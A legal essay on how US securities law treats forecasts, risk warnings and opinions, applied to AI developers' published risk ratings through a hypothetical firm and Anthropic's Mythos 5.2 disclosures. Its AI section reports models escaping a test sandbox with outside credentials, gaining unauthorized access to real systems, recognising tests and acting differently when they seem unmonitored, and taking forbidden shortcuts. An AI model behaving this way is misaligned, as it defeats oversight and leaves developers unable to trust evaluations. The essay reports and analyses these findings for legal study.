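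Knowledge that a prediction has no basis is easier to prove than knowledge that it will fail. Daniel would have to show only that Calder's chief executive knew nobody had any basis for the $2 billion figure, not that she knew revenue would be $1.5 billion. This standard also strengthens the case against the executive who knows that her finance team has serious doubts but doesn't ask what they are. She may not know the team's figure, but Daniel could argue that the doubts are an undisclosed fact that undermines the forecast.

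The American Express investors still lost, in what the Second Circuit called a close case. The court found it plausible that the executives knew they had no basis for their prediction, since they had just learned that nobody could estimate the losses. But it was more convinced by an innocent explanation, which was that the executives knew the losses would grow but believed they would stay well below $182 million. Chenault had ordered a review immediately, and its estimate of $400 million "stunned" him, according to the newspaper article the investors relied on. The investors also offered no motive for a lie that would come out within weeks.

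### Warnings about a risk that has already occurred

Courts agree more readily when the company already knew of a past event that made its warning misleading. Harman International made car audio systems and portable navigation devices. In April 2007 its chief executive told analysts that a plan to sell 618,000 of the navigation devices that year was "proceeding," although the company had sold only 300,000 in nine months. He expected to cut the company's stock of unsold devices from $75 million to $15 million by the end of June.

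According to the complaint, much of that stock was obsolete because Harman had changed the design early that year. By June it had agreed to sell 100,000 devices for $110 less than the usual price of $350 each, and it missed its sales plan by more than 200,000 units. In September the chief financial officer still spoke of continued "growth and expansion" in the business. In January 2008 Harman cut its earnings forecast, citing pressure on device prices, and its shares lost nearly 40% in a day.

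Harman International had warned that it might have trouble developing new products and that competitors might introduce better designs. In 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that these warnings weren't enough to have the case dismissed (*In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation*). Judge Rogers wrote that a warning isn't meaningful if it is misleading in light of existing facts. She borrowed an older comparison to a hiker who warns a companion about a ditch, knowing that the Grand Canyon is almost certainly one foot away. Harman's warnings also hadn't changed between April and September, although the problem had become much worse.

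The warnings failed because of what had happened in the warehouse, so Rogers didn't need to resolve the dispute over "or" and decide whether an executive's knowledge matters. Harman asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether judges can consider a company's knowledge when they assess its warnings. The Court declined in February 2016, as recorded in SCOTUSblog's *Harman International Industries, Inc. v. Arkansas Public Employees Retirement System* (2016).

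The rule depends on whether an event has already happened or is only likely to happen. The Second Circuit accepted the same principle in the American Express case but thought it didn't apply, because the executives knew only that the portfolio would very likely deteriorate. If one of Calder's two big customers has already canceled, a warning that customers "can leave" is misleading. If the customer has only told the chief executive in confidence that it will probably leave in the fall, it is much less certain that the warning is misleading, though investors would want to know in both cases.

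In the cases so far, companies used warnings to defend other statements, but investors can also sue over the warning itself. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that privacy problems could harm its business, and in its next two quarterly reports it said its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed investors to sue over those reports because a warning that presents a risk as purely hypothetical can mislead when the risk has already happened. Google had fixed the bug, but the court didn't think that made the exposure immaterial to a business that depends on users' trust.

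The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could improperly obtain its users' data and that this could harm its business. Investors alleged that the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained such data. Facebook replied that its warning was about harm to the business, which hadn't happened yet. A divided panel held that the warning could be misleading even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the case later that month without ruling on it, which left the decision standing.

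The Sixth Circuit took a different view in a 2015 case about Yum! Brands, a fast-food company. It described risk disclosures as "inherently prospective" and wrote that they aren't meant to tell investors which harms are already affecting a company. *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* (2026), by the law firm Katten, quotes the opinion, which was unpublished and so doesn't bind later panels of that court. The disagreement is about how investors read the word "could." If a reasonable investor takes "hackers could steal our data" to imply that no serious theft has happened, the sentence is a half-truth when one already has. But if investors expect the risk section to discuss only the future, the sentence implies nothing about the past.

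Recent appellate rulings favor investors. In 2025 the Second Circuit let a suit proceed against Peloton, an exercise bike company, which had warned that excess inventory might force it to sell at a discount. The investors said Peloton already had too much inventory and was already discounting. The trial judge had held that the safe harbor protected the warning, and the appeals court reversed the outcome without discussing that holding.

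The Ninth Circuit discussed this question in February 2026, in a case about the toy company Funko. Investors alleged that Funko had warned of possible inventory and warehouse problems while it was already having them. As Katten reports, the court held that the safe harbor didn't apply, because such a warning implies a claim about the present, that the problem hasn't occurred yet. On this reasoning, the "or" between the safe harbor's routes doesn't matter, because none of them covers such a claim.

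### Specific, current and consistent with what the company knows

Based on these rulings, a lawyer could advise Calder to make its warnings current, specific to its business and to the prediction, and consistent with what it already knows. Katten gives similar advice and recommends that when a company can quantify a risk, it add enough context to show how severe the risk is.

Two New York trial court decisions from 2026 show how the details of a warning can affect whether a suit proceeds. MongoDB, a database company, had warned that customers might use its main product, Atlas, more slowly than it expected, and had disclosed that some had already declined to renew or expand their subscriptions. The judge dismissed the suit. Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for vehicles, had warned that its profit margins would shrink as it sold more sensors for driver-assistance systems. The warning was specific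 and accurate, but investors could still sue because they alleged that Hesai had left out the size of the existing margin gap between its two product lines. A company can therefore mislead investors about the size of a risk even when it describes the direction correctly.

Being specific carries its own risk. Katten cites an example from an earlier New York case, in which a company warns that the price of its main raw material "may rise above $5 next quarter." A reader would conclude that the price is now below $5. A warning that prices "may rise" would have implied much less. If Calder warns that attackers "could" get past its safeguards, a judge may or may not read this as a claim that nobody has. If it warns that attackers could do so "for the first time," the claim is explicit, and one report from its testers can prove it false.

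The test doesn't fully resolve the case of the chief executive who called her own forecast a fantasy, and the result could depend on which court hears it. Her warnings about customers and chips were specific, current and true, so under *Harris* they would probably protect Calder. Under *Asher*, Daniel could argue that the company left out its principal risk, which was whatever had led the finance team to expect only $1.5 billion. He could also argue that the team's lower projection was itself a past fact, because the spreadsheet existed before the press release. But American Express defended itself successfully on that point, so a judge might see the projection as just another prediction.

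## Is an AI risk estimate a prediction, an opinion or a fact?

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports some of the evidence. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. In most scenarios, the model could complete its task only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

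A court would split this material into several claims and apply different rules to them.

| Claim | Kind | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios | Fact | Liability if the figure is false or a half-truth; no safe harbor |
| Filters block high-risk requests | Fact | The same |
| The risk is low | Opinion | *Omnicare* (2015), explained below |
| The model will behave in use much as it did in tests | Implied prediction | The 1995 safe harbor, if the definition covers it; otherwise *Omnicare* and the bespeaks caution doctrine |
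| The company will carry out a further safety review | Plan | The 1995 safe harbor, if the company qualifies |

The 1995 safe harbor protects only companies that already report to the SEC, so Anthropic couldn't have used it for this rating. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* placed the release on the eve of the company's stock market debut. But whether a rating is a prediction, an opinion or a fact matters for every rating Anthropic publishes as a listed company.

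### Sorting the claims

The test figures are the easiest to classify. If the model had left the sandbox in 13% of scenarios, the 3.1% figure would be false, and no accompanying warning would protect the company. The rating is also partly factual, because a company can misreport its own conclusion. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected a summary that gave the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "low" when the assessment had concluded "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone could find that error by comparing the two passages, but there was no way to check whether the risk really was very low.

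The judgment that the risk is low is an opinion, and it depends on a long argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims about the risk of misalignment, meaning roughly that a model acts in ways its developer or a reasonable person would reject. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through them one by one. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides most of that risk into types, and for each type multiplies three factors:

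*probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated*

Anthropic mostly uses words such as "low" and "very unlikely" to argue how large these factors are. It concluded that its claims supported a rating of "very low," but chose "low" because, it said, recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. So "low" combines an estimate with an allowance for error in that estimate.

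For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the August argument instead of writing a new one. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the company found the new model better at acting covertly, but not by enough to invalidate the first of the eight claims. Gains in capability also weakened two other claims, but Anthropic thought it still had more than enough support for its conclusions. Thezvi tentatively agreed with the "low" rating but complained that such ratings are "a function of vibes."

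If a risk rating is loosely defined, a company might defend it as puffery, a statement too vague for any investor to rely on. That defense would work better for a company that called its model "low-risk" in an advertisement than for Anthropic, which uses "low" as a step on a scale, so investors can learn something when the rating changes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of the August report led with the change from "very low" to "low."

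Statements about safeguards often mix plans with facts. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it planned to assess the transcripts of an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported while testing Mythos 5. If Anthropic meant this, the statement was true when made, even if the company never carries out the plan. A claim that a safeguard is already running is true only if the safeguard is running. The contractor chats in The Next Web's headline took place over eleven months. If a listed company in that position had told investors that its filters screened all its traffic, the claim would have been false, even if the company sincerely intended to fix the gap.

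A reassuring sentence can also cover less than it seems to. In April, Anthropic wrote of an earlier Mythos model, "we believe there is an achievable path to significant improvement." The first half of the sentence limited this belief to "at least" the alignment failures the company had already identified. An investor who quoted only the second half would be suing over a broader statement than the company made.

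### Does the 1995 definition cover a probability of harm?

The statutory definition of a forward-looking statement covers financial projections, business plans, economic performance and the assumptions behind them. No court appears to have decided whether it also covers an estimate of the chance that a product will cause a catastrophe.

On a narrow reading, the statutory definition of a forward-looking statement doesn't cover an AI risk estimate. Suppose Calder AI tells investors that there is a 1 in 500 chance that its model will help someone kill a thousand people this year. That estimate is about deaths, not the company's financial items, plans or economic performance. Congress also let the SEC add further kinds of projection by rule, which would have been unnecessary if the list in the definition already covered every claim about the future.

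A broader reading relies on the statute's entries for plans and assumptions. The statute covers plans "relating to" a company's products, and a developer rates a model's risk partly to decide whether and how to release it. It also covers assumptions "underlying or relating to" a financial forecast. If Calder forecasts $2 billion in revenue on the assumption that no disaster will force it to withdraw its model, then its estimate of the chance of such a disaster is arguably part of that forecast. Courts have read the definition broadly before. One judge treated a company's remark that its difficulties were "now behind us" as a prediction.

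The narrow reading fits the words better when a risk estimate appears alone in a safety report, but the broad reading becomes plausible when a company ties the estimate to a forecast or a release plan. Calder could therefore improve its protection by rewriting its estimate as a sentence about money. "We expect safety incidents to reduce revenue by less than 5%" is plainly a financial projection, but the public would learn much less from it about the danger.

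The definition also covers outside reviewers' reports, but only where they assess the company's own forward-looking statements. On the narrow reading, a hired evaluator who checks a risk rating therefore loses the protection too.

A single statement can combine a present fact with a prediction. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met when the company "observes or expects" a set degree of acceleration. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its draft registration statement to disclose that it had met this threshold. thezvi's excerpt shows that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. "We have met the threshold" is worded as a claim about the present, but here it depends on a forecast. A judge would have to separate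 the fact that Anthropic made the determination from the prediction behind it.

### When is an opinion false or misleading?

An estimate outside the safe harbor still has some protection as an opinion. The leading case is *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing home residents, and said in the registration statement for a sale of shares that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11, which doesn't require proof of intent. They argued that Omnicare was liable simply because its opinion was wrong.

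The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Kagan reasoned that "we believe our conduct is lawful" states a fact about what the company believes. If the company sincerely believes it, the statement isn't an untrue statement of fact, even if a court later finds the conduct illegal. A statement of opinion can still be false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or if the statement contains a false fact. Kagan's example was a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the best picture because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If competitors have the technology too, she has misstated a fact, even if she sincerely believes her televisions are better.

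A sincere opinion that contains no false facts can still mislead by omission. A reasonable investor expects an opinion in a registration statement to fairly align with the information the company has. If Omnicare had given its legal opinion without consulting a lawyer, against its lawyers' advice, or while knowing that the government took the opposite view, it could have misled investors about the basis for the opinion. The funds alleged that a lawyer had warned Omnicare about one contract. The justices left the lower courts to decide whether omitting that warning was enough for the case to proceed.

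Kagan also wrote that a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that casts doubt on its opinion, because investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence. Investors who sue have to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge that made the opinion misleading. Courts must also read the opinion together with its hedges and the customs of the industry.

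Investors have some idea of what a company does before it gives a legal opinion, but there is much less agreement on what an AI developer should do before it calls catastrophic risk low. This makes the majority's standard in Omnicare awkward for developers, because it depends on what a reasonable investor would expect. A court could find a developer's tests inadequate for its opinion even though the developer trusted them. Justice Scalia, who agreed with only part of the Court's reasoning, would have asked whether the speaker sincerely considered her own basis adequate, so a developer with poor tests and great confidence in them would be protected on this point.

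*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5, under which investors also have to prove scienter. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), investors objected that a drug company had expressed optimism about approval without disclosing that US regulators had repeatedly criticized the design of its trials. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal, reasoning that sophisticated investors know that regulators and drug companies discuss such problems, and that the criticism didn't contradict the company's optimism.

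Anthropic's search for incidents shows how the basis for an opinion can be incomplete. In July 2026, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. It had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Suppose Calder had stopped after its first search and told investors, "We believe there were only three incidents." Calder could sincerely believe this, but if it knew that its search had skipped some relevant logs and didn't tell investors, they would have a good argument that the opinion misled them about the inquiry behind it.

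### When the assessors disagree

Suppose seven people at Calder estimate the chance that its new model will contribute to a catastrophe. Six say 1% and one says 10%, and Calder publishes 1%. Kagan gave a similar example, in which one junior lawyer doubts that a practice is legal and six senior colleagues approve it. She thought leaving out the junior lawyer's doubts would not necessarily mislead anyone.

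Counting how many estimators agree is less useful when the probabilities are small. The average of the seven estimates is about 2.3%, more than twice the published figure, and the one dissenter accounts for over 60% of the total. If investors care about expected losses, the dissenter's estimate may matter more than the other six combined. A court could still find the omission harmless if Calder had good reasons to discount that estimate. Calder would have a harder case if the dissenter was the only person who had studied the model's most dangerous ability.

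Suppose instead that six assessors say 10%, one says 1%, and the chief executive agrees with the one. "I put the chance at 1%" may be her honest opinion, but leaving out her team's view could make it misleading. "Our team puts the chance at 1%" is worse, because anyone with the seven estimates can show that this claim about the team is false. *Omnicare* doesn't settle whose belief counts as the company's when its officers and experts disagree, so a careful company would attribute the estimate to whoever made it.

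Public disagreement is less of a problem. Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the new model hadn't doubled the pace of its AI research. A few days before the release, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published an estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of METR's 100 reruns of the calculation, the factor was 2 or more. The blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out a doubling.

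That criticism of the company's confidence is fair, but it is a weak basis for an *Omnicare* claim. METR's central estimate was below 2 and concerned a later internal model. Its report was also public, so investors could weigh it themselves. Investors would have a stronger claim if a company stated such a belief while it had an unpublished estimate of 2.5.

### When the model may have recognized the test

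A test of a model's behavior is less informative if the model detects the test. Anthropic disclosed that outputs from Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and that this made the models' behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

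Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

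The model's rate of leaving the sandbox could be much higher than 3.1% in scenarios it didn't recognize as tests. If it recognized a share *p* of the scenarios as tests and never left the sandbox in those, its rate in the rest would be 3.1% ÷ (1 − *p*). That would be about 5.4% if *p* were 43%, and 31% if *p* were 90%. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, so this is only an illustration. The published figure would be accurate in every case, but an investor would draw very different conclusions from it.

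There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one test, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Believing that a situation isn't real could also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a model that believes this may take actions it would avoid in the real world.

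Anthropic's disclosures help it considerably under *Omnicare*. An investor who read that the model often suspected it was being tested, and that this made its real behavior harder to predict, would not assume that the sandbox figure applies to ordinary use. The August report also listed as a limitation that awareness of testing might be more common than Anthropic believed. A company that advertised a fall from 39% to 3.1% without these disclosures would be telling a half-truth.

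The harder case is a company that discloses the problem in general terms but leaves out specific evidence of it. Suppose Calder warns that its model "may sometimes recognize tests," while an internal experiment shows that its rate of unsafe behavior rises from 3% to 30% when the model classifies its situation as unmonitored. The warning and the 3% figure are both true, but the experiment so weakens the basis for a "low" rating that omitting it would probably mislead investors. If Calder had never run the experiment, investors would have to argue that a reasonable investor expects a developer to run it before giving such a rating.

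When the developer receives the evidence also matters. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reported that AISI's pre-release tests of models showed a weakening in several properties that make AI systems monitorable. Such findings are part of what a developer knew if an evaluator shared them before the developer published its rating. Findings that arrive later can't show that the original opinion was misleading, though they may make repeating it risky.

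### Probability and magnitude

Even a dishonest estimate creates no liability to investors unless it is material. To decide whether an uncertain event is material, judges weigh its probability and its magnitude, following the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). In 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it had been talking to Combustion Engineering. In December 1978 its board approved Combustion's offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold for less after the first denial sued.

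The company Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and instead applied a test that balances how likely a merger is with how much it would matter. Board resolutions and instructions to bankers can show how likely it is. The sizes of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price show how much it would matter.

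The same reasoning works for a disaster. Suppose Calder's shares trade at $50, and its executives privately expect two things might go wrong this year:

- There is a 40% chance that a large customer leaves, which would cut the share price by $2. The expected loss is 0.40 × $2 = $0.80.
- There is a 3% chance of an AI incident so serious that regulators take the model off the market, which would cut the price by $40. The expected loss is 0.03 × $40 = $1.20.

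The incident matters more, although it is much less likely. If the chief executive tells investors that its probability is 0.5%, she understates the expected loss by $1 a share (0.025 × $40). Whether 2% of the share price is material depends on the circumstances. The Court called for balancing probability and magnitude but didn't require judges to multiply them, and some investors would care more about a small chance of losing most of their investment than the expected loss suggests.

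Anthropic's risk formula also combines probability with harm, but it measures harm to the world instead of harm to the company. Suppose one attack kills ten people and investigators trace it to Calder's model, so customers leave and each share loses $20. Another attack kills a thousand people, but nobody ever connects it to Calder. If each attack has a 1% probability, the first reduces the expected value of a share by 20 cents and the second doesn't reduce it at all. A company could therefore misstate the larger danger to the public without misstating anything material to its investors.

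### A harm that would destroy the market

The materiality test is harder to apply when the disaster would also destroy the stock market. A shareholder with one $50 share of Calder can lose at most $50, whether the company goes bankrupt or civilization ends. She would care more about civilization ending, but securities law is concerned with what matters to her as an investor, and selling Calder to buy shares in another company wouldn't protect her from the end of civilization.

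Even if a catastrophe would affect every investment equally, there is still a good argument that an estimate of its risk is material, because people would react to the estimate itself. If Calder admitted to a 1% chance of ending civilization, governments might restrict its models and customers might leave long before any catastrophe. These reactions would hurt Calder far more than the bakery.

Reliance raises a similar problem, because investors who rely on the market price must be able to answer evidence that the misstatement didn't affect it. Traders have little reason to bet on an event after which nobody could collect, though the risk could still lower prices. For example, a share that pays $2.50 a year forever is worth $50 to investors who require a 5% return. If they come to believe there is a 1% chance each year that everything ends, they will require roughly 6%, and the share will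 be worth about $42. But the same calculation applies to every similar share, and experts who measure an investor's loss usually subtract the movement of the wider market. Here that would remove almost the whole loss.

Shareholders in other companies would probably have no claim against Calder either. In 2022 the Second Circuit ruled that investors in IFF, a flavorings company that had acquired Frutarom, could not sue Frutarom over what it had said about itself, because they hadn't bought Frutarom's shares.

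Compensation is impossible if a disaster leaves no courts. It could also fail after a much smaller one that bankrupts the company, because under US bankruptcy law, ordinary creditors are paid before shareholders who claim they were defrauded.

Investors' suits can therefore address such a lie only if the truth comes out before the disaster. Suppose Calder's chief executive tells investors that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, but a leaked memo shows that she believes it is 1%. Regulators suspend the model, and Calder's shares fall by $15 while the rest of the market barely moves. Daniel, who bought shares after hearing the lower figure, now has a loss that a court can measure. His damages would reflect what the suspension cost Calder's shareholders, but would include nothing for the danger to everyone else.

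## What happened when companies misstated safety before a disaster?

Investors and the SEC have sued over what companies said about safety before a dam collapsed, an oil well blew out and a driverless car dragged a pedestrian. In each case the danger to the public also threatened the share price, so these are the closest precedents for a suit over a misstated AI risk.

### Vale's stability certificates

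In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, whose shares also trade in the US. In filings between October 2016 and December 2018, Vale told investors that it had found no anomalies in its dams. It also claimed that its independent stability declarations met Brazilian rules and international best practice, according to Compliance Week's *SEC accuses Vale of safety audit manipulation in 2019 dam collapse*. Its sustainability reports assured investors that all its dams had stability certificates.

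The SEC sued Vale in April 2022, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent certificates. Vale allegedly used laboratory data it knew to be faulty and hid information from auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *SEC Charges Vale with Securities Law Violations after Brumadinho Dam Collapse*. The dams did have certificates, but if the allegations are right, the certificates were worthless. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it gave outside evaluators a less capable version of its model and then reported that they had found no serious risk.

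The SEC treated the danger of a dam collapse as a financial risk to Vale's investors. Its complaint, quoted in Cooley PubCo's *Sustainability reports not liability free* (2023), alleged that Vale had misled investors about the stability of its dams, its safety practices and the "actual risk of catastrophic financial consequences" if a dam collapsed. The complaint relied heavily on Vale's sustainability reports, so a company can't assume that a safety report is protected from securities claims because it isn't a formal securities filing.

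Vale settled with the SEC in March 2023, so no court decided whether it had committed fraud. It agreed to pay $55.9 million, including a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in disgorgement (giving up gains from the alleged violation). Vale neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal of its claims of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023). The SEC can settle on those terms because some of its claims don't require intent. The settlement was less than 1.4% of what shareholders lost after the collapse, when Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion.

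### BP before and after the explosion

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded, and oil poured from the well for months. BP had been telling investors since 2007 that it was becoming safer. After a deadly explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker had recommended changes to how the company prevented explosions and leaks. BP claimed it was making those changes and introducing a new safety management system across its operations.

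Judge Keith Ellison, in the federal trial court in Houston, let investors sue over some of these statements, including BP's claim that it had "made real progress" in process safety, as quoted in Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas offers guidance as to the types of representations*. This was more than puffery because BP was describing its progress on a published list of recommendations, and someone could check how many it had carried out. He also let investors sue over BP's precise claims about the rig's safety record. He did not let them sue over its general statements about a "commitment to safety" and a "safety culture", as the law blog The Race to the Bottom reports.

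Ellison also thought the investors had sufficiently alleged that BP overstated the size of the spill it could handle, and that it knowingly retaliated against workers who raised safety concerns while denying it. He still dismissed eight of the ten individual defendants, according to The D&O Diary's *BP Deepwater Horizon Securities Suit, Though Narrowed, Survives Dismissal Motion* (2012). The complaint supported a strong inference of scienter only for Tony Hayward, the chief executive, and Douglas Suttles, a senior executive over exploration and production. Hayward had accepted responsibility for process safety and spoken publicly about measurable improvements, so it was hard to believe he didn't know how the work was going.

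The investors then had to show how much the safety statements had cost them. Their expert added up the falls in BP's share price on eight days of bad news, subtracted the part that reflected risks investors already knew about, and got a maximum of $18.53 a share. In *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation* (2014), Ellison refused to let people who had bought before the explosion sue as a class on that basis. The $18.53 mostly measured the cost of the disaster, but the typical buyer had lost only the extra he had paid because BP looked safer than it was.

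BP's expert illustrated the difference with marbles. In the example, a company must draw one marble from an urn of 100 and pay $1 million if it is red. The company tells investors that one marble is red, but two are. The expected loss is therefore $20,000 rather than $10,000, so the lie inflates the company's value by $10,000. If the company draws a red marble, its value falls by $990,000, but it would have fallen by nearly as much if the company had told the truth.

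The same arithmetic applies to an AI disaster. In general, the overpayment is

*(true probability − stated probability) × fall in the share price if the disaster happens*

Because Calder's chief executive told investors the chance of the incident was 0.5% instead of 3%, Daniel overpaid by $1 a share. If the incident happens, he loses about $40 a share and can recover about $1. A company therefore faces much smaller damages for hiding the risk of a rare catastrophe than for hiding the risk of a likely one, even when the lie is just as deliberate.

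BP's investors replied that if they had known the truth, they could have sold their shares and avoided the whole loss. Ellison accepted that this might be true of an investor who would not have bought the shares at any price. But each investor would have to prove that separately, whereas the "fraud on the market" presumption assumes that they all trusted the price. An investor who would still have bought BP, only for less, can't blame the misstatement for the explosion. The 1934 Act can compensate investors for false statements about a safety system, but not for the failure to install it.

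The class of people who bought shares after the explosion did better, and Ellison let it proceed. BP's executives had publicly estimated the leak at 1,000 barrels a day and later at 5,000. Investors alleged that internal estimates reached as high as 92,000, and the true rate turned out to be about 60,000. Because the disaster had already happened and BP had allegedly hidden its size, the later fall in the share price was a plausible measure of how much these buyers had overpaid.

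The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld both decisions in *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case in May 2016. A commentator in The D&O Diary thought the ruling had nearly eliminated the risk to companies from such claims in that circuit. BP agreed to pay $175 million to settle the later buyers' claims. It had already agreed in 2012 to pay the SEC $525 million over the low estimates of the leak.

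Of these precedents, the leak is the most similar to a case where an AI developer publishes a low risk estimate while its staff privately estimate a much higher risk. But engineers could eventually measure how much oil had escaped, whereas there is no way to determine after the fact whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1% or 10%.

### Why "Level 4" was actionable and "fully driverless" was not

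Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and Cruise soon recalled its entire fleet. GM's shares fell by about 2% to 5% on each of three days of bad news.

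GM's investors sued under Rule 10b-5 in *Shamoon v. GM*. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal trial court in Detroit decided which claims could continue (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*). She had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, so she didn't find that anyone had committed fraud, and she awarded no money. She also didn't rule on the PSLRA's safe harbor.

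The investors argued that Cruise's taxis weren't "fully driverless" because remote operators helped them. According to the complaint, Cruise had 1.5 workers for each vehicle, and they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar concluded that a reasonable investor would have understood the phrase to mean that there was no safety driver in the car, which was true. GM and Cruise had consistently explained it that way, Cruise and the press had disclosed the remote operators, and California's rules allowed for them.

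She reached a different conclusion about a statement by Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, that the taxis operated with "the human out of the loop," which could mean that no human was involved at all. But the claim against him failed because the investors hadn't shown that he knew how much the taxis relied on remote help.

**"Level 4"** is a technical grade from the Society of Automotive Engineers. A Level 4 system must do all the driving itself in the conditions it is designed for and, if something goes wrong, bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Investors alleged that Cruise's taxis often stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and needed staff to come and move them. Remote operators also directed the driving 2% to 4% of the time, for example by telling a car to reverse or make a U-turn. If the investors were right, the taxis met neither requirement.

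The term "Level 4" gave the judge a written standard to compare with the facts, even though it sounds vaguer than "fully driverless" to most people. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) concludes from this that technical jargon can work against a company. The same could happen to an AI developer that claims to have reached a named security level in its published safety framework. If the framework defines the level precisely, investors can compare the developer's safeguards with the definition.

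The claim that Cruise's taxis were **"safer than a human driver"** was also specific, but Kumar dismissed the investors' challenge to it because they had offered no comparable data about human drivers. They calculated that cars would hit more than 27 children a day if everyone drove as Cruise's taxis did, but they didn't say how many children human drivers hit. An investor who challenges a claim that one AI model is safer than another would likewise need evidence about both models.

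### What Cruise's executives knew

The complaint cited reports of problems that people had submitted to the DMV, press reports, and accounts from former employees to show that the taxis didn't work as Cruise claimed. But the evidence about what executives knew came mostly from inside the company. Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, and the chief operating officer, Wayne West, allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened, as well as briefings on the most serious safety risks. Former employees also claimed that Vogt got a call each time staff had to retrieve a broken-down taxi, which happened almost every night.

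Kumar therefore let the Level 4 claims continue against Vogt, West and Cruise. She dismissed them against GM and its chief executive, Mary Barra, who had chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates. The complaint did not show that Barra had seen the particular facts that made "Level 4" false. An executive who gets only general updates can thus be safer from a suit, which gives her a reason not to ask for details.

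Dealings with regulators mattered more in the claims about the accident itself. Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the taxi dragged the woman, and talking points that left out the dragging. Vogt had insisted on approving anything Cruise released, and he already knew what had happened. Cruise told some regulators the truth but withheld the full video from others. Kumar saw no legitimate reason for this, which helped persuade her that the omission was deliberate. The claims over these half-truths continued against Vogt and Cruise.

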